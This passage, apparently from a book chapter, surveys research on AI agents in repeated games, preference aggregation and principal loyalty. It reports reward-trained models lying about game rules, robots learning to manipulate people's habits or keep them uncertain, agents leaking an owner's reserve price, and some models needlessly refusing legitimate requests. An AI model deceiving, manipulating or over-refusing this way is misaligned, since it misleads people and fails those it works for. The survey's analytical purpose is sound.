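An agent that looks only one move ahead can't use such incentives. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, under certain conditions, agents that only predict the next move and respond to it end up close to an equilibrium of the single-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. To sustain cooperation, an agent has to consider how its current move will affect its partner's later moves.

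### S# and experiments with people

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperating with Machines*, developed S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm that chooses among such rules as it plays:

1. Before the game, it uses the payoffs to compute a set of possible strategies.
2. It estimates the most that each strategy could earn and sets aside those that fall short of its aspiration level, the average payoff it considers achievable.
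3. Among the rest, it looks for strategies that fit its partner's latest proposal.
4. It follows one of them for several rounds, sending messages that match its plan.
5. It adjusts its aspiration level to what it has earned and chooses again.

Their three user studies involved 220 people and 472 games. In the third, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and another game with each other and with S#. Without messages, people didn't often establish cooperation with either partner. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both cases.

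Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Once S# had established cooperation, it rarely defected, and it usually did what it said it would. Many people defected after several rounds of cooperation, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke some of their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

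The interface hid whether the partner was a person or a machine, and many participants couldn't tell. The study therefore doesn't show how people would treat S# if they knew it was a machine. The high cooperation rates with GPT-5.2, which people knew was an AI, suggest that disclosure need not prevent cooperation when players can talk.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Language models can lose their cooperative habits when developers train them to maximise their own payoffs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several models this way in three two-player games, and every model became greedy. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that changes how strongly training reinforces each move.

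An advantage measures how much better a move turned out than expected. Let $A_t^1$ be the advantage for the agent at step $t$ and $A_t^2$ the advantage for its partner. Ordinary reinforcement learning weights a move by $A_t^1$ alone. Advantage Alignment uses

$$A_t^1 + c\,A_t^2 \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A_k^1,$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the game has recently been going for the agent. If it has gone well, training reinforces moves that help the partner, and if it has gone badly, training reinforces moves that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat.

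In one of their games, two models divide coins. The models' private rock-paper-scissors hands determine which values each coin at 10 and which at 1. They exchange messages and then propose a split. Both do best in the long run if they reveal their hands honestly and give the coins to whoever values them more. The table shows average rewards per round.

| Pairing | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
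| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative with cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment model lost little to the greedy one, but it took some advantage of the cooperative one.

Piche and colleagues also trained new opponents against frozen models, much as researchers had tested KataGo. An opponent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model, learned to exploit it, sometimes by falsely claiming that scissors beat rock. Opponents trained against the Advantage Alignment models learned to cooperate instead.

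The method isn't yet dependable. Two of eight training runs still produced greedy models, and all three attempts with a model from another family failed. Training also requires access to the other player's payoffs, and the experiments didn't include people.

### Retraining the human model

Designers can also update the human model after people have interacted with the agent. Azaria proposes building a model, finding the best agent for it, letting a new group of people interact with that agent, and retraining the model on the results.

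In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analyse such loops. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\varepsilon$ measure how much people's behaviour shifts when the deployed model changes, and let $c$ be a constant that depends on how training penalises errors. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable penalties, each retraining multiplies the distance to a stable model by at most $\varepsilon c$. If $\varepsilon c = 0.5$, five rounds of retraining remove at least about 97% of the original distance. If $\varepsilon c$ is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

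This can happen on the narrow road. Suppose 30% of people yield to a car that always pushes, and 50% yield to a car that always yields. The pushing car records a yielding rate of 30%, which makes yielding the better policy. After the car switches, the rate rises to 50%, and pushing looks better again. The car alternates indefinitely, even though always yielding would earn 45 and always pushing only 30.

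Retraining can also settle on the wrong policy. Suppose the two rates are 60% and 90%. The planner chooses to push at either rate, so it keeps pushing and correctly predicts a payoff of 60, although always yielding would give 65. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adjusts the retraining procedure so that it settles on the best model. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the model retraining settles on is close to the best one when people's behaviour changes only a little.

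Both failures occur because the human model uses one yielding rate for every policy. Azaria suggests that the model could instead take the agent's actions as input. A designer could run yielding and pushy cars in comparable places and record how people respond to each. This costs more and exposes some people to the worse policy, so the designer would have to start with simulation or a closed track.

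He also proposes a two-level human model. The upper level represents the person's goals and learns from real people, while the lower level turns those goals into actions and can keep adapting to the agent in simulation. This lets the simulated person behave strategically without new recordings, but the designer still has to check that real people adapt the same way.

Retraining doesn't guarantee a good relationship either. Azaria warns that the agent and the people may both become selfish as they respond to each other, so he recommends combining retraining with a method such as the weighted objective.

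### Planning with several models

Azaria suggests another way to reduce overestimation, which is to train several human models and plan for whichever predicted action is worst for the agent. Suppose three models of the narrow road predict that the person will yield 30%, 56% and 70% of the time. In the worst case, the 30% rate, pushing earns 30 and yielding earns 35, so the agent yields. If it uses the average rate of 52%, pushing earns 52 and yielding earns 46, so it pushes.

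Azaria would let the agent use the average or median prediction when its payoff and the person's are highly correlated. But their interests can still conflict when the correlation is high, as at the pedestrian crossing, so it isn't a safe reason to be less cautious.

Using several models helps when they make different mistakes, but they may all miss the same strategic behaviour if they all learned from people who had never interacted with the agent. Azaria expects adding random noise to a single model to reduce overestimation, but the noise doesn't represent how people adapt to the agent either.

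### Influencing people's future behaviour

An agent that can predict how people adapt can also choose its actions to change what they do next. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) introduced LILI, a method for doing this. A robot using LILI learns a compact description of its partner's strategy, predicts how that strategy will change after each encounter, and maximises its reward over many encounters.

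Stanford HAI's *To Cooperate Better, Robots Need To Think About Hidden Agendas* (2020) describes a test in which two robots played air hockey. The shooter aimed away from where the goalkeeper had last blocked a shot. The goalkeeper learned to use this habit to draw shots to the spot it defended best, and eventually blocked more than 90% of them.

Stanford HAI reports similar but less impressive results against a human shooter. But according to the research paper, the team dropped a planned test with human opponents because the robot had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when people shot imperfectly. A later method, *RILI* (2022), trains with partners who adapt in different ways, but it may still fail with someone who adapts very differently from those partners.

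Such a robot can learn to influence people without being programmed to. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) describes influence as a natural result of maximising reward over repeated interactions. This creates a risk of manipulation, because the robot can earn reward either by helping a person to coordinate or by exploiting her habits or false beliefs. The language model that lied about rock-paper-scissors had also learned to do so because it earned more reward.

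Sagheb and colleagues came close to this line when they looked for ways to make a robot's influence last. They rewarded the robot for keeping people uncertain about whether it was trying to avoid collisions, and they acknowledge that such robots may mislead people. In a test with 11 people, a drone repeatedly crossed their path as they carried blocks across a room. The ordinary leader-follower drone always backed off at the same distance, and people seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to it, though this trend wasn't statistically significant. The unpredictable drone varied that distance and spent significantly less time reversing over 25 encounters.

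A drone could announce that it varies this distance and keep its advantage, just as the robot goalkeeper can reveal that it dives at random. But people who share a space with a machine need to be sure that it is trying not to hit them. A designer can check for manipulation by asking whether the machine's influence would still work if the person understood it. A less ambitious objective also helps, since a robot rewarded only for the current encounter gains nothing by changing what the person does in the next one.

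### Asking for preferences without rewarding lies

People can also try to influence an agent through what they tell it. Suppose three housemates want their shared heating set to 18, 20 and 23 °C. If the system uses the average of their requests, honest answers give 20.3 °C. The third housemate can get 23 °C by asking for 31. The first then has a reason to ask for a much lower temperature. If the system accepts requests from 10 to 30 °C, these two end up asking for 10 and 30, and their requests no longer show what temperature either of them wants.

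The median is the middle request, here 20 °C. The third housemate doesn't change it by asking for 31 instead of 23, and could move it only by asking for less than 20, which would make the house colder. None of the three can therefore do better by misreporting their favourite temperature. This result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has a favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction.

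The median also doesn't reflect how much people care. If the third housemate were ill and needed 23 °C, the system would still choose 20. The median can also fail if people want their own answer chosen. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) shows that they would then all converge on the same answer, which may not be what any of them believes.

When a system can check answers against the truth, it can reward accuracy. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation app that asks drivers about traffic, later checks their answers against road sensors, and gives more weight to drivers who have been accurate. They prove that honesty is then in each driver's interest, and that the total shortfall compared with the most accurate driver grows only as the square root of the number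 of rounds. If the app takes the median answer instead, the average shortfall per round need not shrink at all. The method can't be used for preferences such as a housemate's preferred temperature, because no sensor can check them.

Payments are another option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) applies a classic auction method that charges each person for the loss her report causes others, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But housemates may not want to pay each other for heat, and a given payment matters less to a richer person.

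### Several principals

The same incentive to exaggerate arises when an agent learns from what people do. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) extends the assistance game to several people. The robot maximises the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about her own, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. A person can gain by acting as if she liked something more than she does. Fickinger and colleagues show that, for a common type of learning algorithm, a computer can quickly work out the most effective misleading demonstration.

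Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations, is a real example of people responding strategically to an agent. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments, partly by sending extreme messages, which pulled its behaviour further than moderate ones would have.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a voting rule makes honesty everyone's best choice whatever preferences people have, it must either let one person decide, allow only two possible outcomes, or choose at random between rules of these kinds. The result doesn't apply to the median only because the median's guarantee of honesty assumes that people's preferences are restricted.

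Fickinger and colleagues escape it by making people live with the direct consequences of their demonstrations. Suppose the heating system learns from the temperature each housemate chooses when home alone. Someone who chooses 31 °C to influence the system then has to sit in a very hot house. If people care enough about these immediate consequences, compared with what the robot will do later, honest behaviour is best under any rule. In a vote among three people on three options, lying was advantageous in a third of cases, but in only a ninth when the direct consequences had the same weight as the outcome. This doesn't work for ratings or survey answers, because people can falsify them without facing such consequences.

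*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that training with a single user provides no rule for settling conflicts between users, so a language model that serves several people may side with whoever writes most assertively. This may happen even if nobody lies.

### Preference training for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on many labellers, who compare pairs of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who misreport their preferences to steer the resulting model. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting.

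The existing methods they examined are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can make one of these methods produce an almost arbitrarily bad policy. In their example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else gains influence by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

A fully strategyproof method has a different drawback. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labellers, it can't guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best possible average payoff, or 10% with ten labellers. This is because, as voting theory shows, a method that nobody can manipulate may have to follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options, however bad the result is for the others.

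Their compromise is to estimate each labeller's preferences separately and take the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. Labellers can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks with more data. The policy approaches the best one as the numbers of labellers and comparisons increase.

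This guarantee assumes that each labeller compares a wide enough range of answers and that the model can adjust every feature independently. Real answers involve trade-offs, for instance between being brief and being complete. The median is still a sensible protection against extreme reports, but language models may not meet the conditions under which it is close to optimal.

### Rules for principals and counterparties

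An agent needs to know whom it works for before it weighs what people tell it. In Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, the principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with the model, and the users. Other people in a conversation are not principals, though Claude should give weight to their interests. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that covers instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

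These rules don't make every user a principal in the same sense. A customer may be the user of a shop's chatbot while the shop is its operator, and their interests conflict over the price. The designer still has to specify what the agent may concede, as the staff discounts at Claudius's shop showed.

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested whether language models stay loyal when they deal with a counterparty. In one scenario, an agent is selling a car for $15,000, and the owner has told it not to reveal that she would accept $12,000. An agent that tries to help whomever it is talking to may tell the buyer her minimum, give in to an ultimatum, or hint that she is eager to sell.

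The benchmark also includes harmless requests from the owner, so an agent can't succeed by refusing everything. Nine of the 13 models failed in at most 19.5% of cases, and three failed in more than half. Those three rarely leaked anything, but they refused or missed legitimate requests in 67% of conversations.

| Group | Failed to follow a legitimate request | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|
| Nine better models | 14% | 12% |
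| Three worst models | 67% | 3% |

A test that counted only leaks would have ranked the three worst models highest. Li and Shi gave models seven rules about loyalty. They also trained smaller models to imitate a larger one that had such rules. With both methods, fewer leaks came with more needless refusals, and neither method eliminated both problems. Language models judged most of the results, and some of the tested models, including GPT-5, have since been replaced by newer ones.

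*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains models against counterparties that may infer the principal's private information from what the agent says, or feed the agent misleading information to change its decisions. A 4-billion-parameter model outperformed an earlier 8-billion-parameter model on Li and Shi's benchmark, but a better overall score doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared.

The agent's loyalty needs limits, because an agent that served only its principal might lie to the buyer about the car's brakes. The designer can forbid such lies without making the buyer a principal, by requiring the agent to be honest about the car while keeping the owner's minimum price private.

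### The Concordia contest

Many real tasks combine negotiation, promises, reputation and group pressure. The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents in simulations of such mixed-motive social situations. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*.

The 25 competing teams designed agents for five kinds of situation:

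- merchants haggling over prices
- friends who prefer different pubs but want to go out together
- workers deciding whether to strike
- villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants playing games such as Chicken on a reality show

The organisers then changed the details and the other characters for the final tests. In some tests, copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group, which showed whether they could keep cooperating when a few selfish newcomers joined. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the group's existing habits.

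The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly outperformed the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Scores were lower in situations that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the others in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. An agent that never enforces agreements encourages others to exploit it, which conditional cooperation is meant to prevent.

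All the teams had to use Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's strongest models can do. Some teams reported that their agents did much better in the practice situations, which suggests that the agents had adapted too closely to those situations. The other characters were language models too, and the contest didn't measure how people would have responded to the agents.
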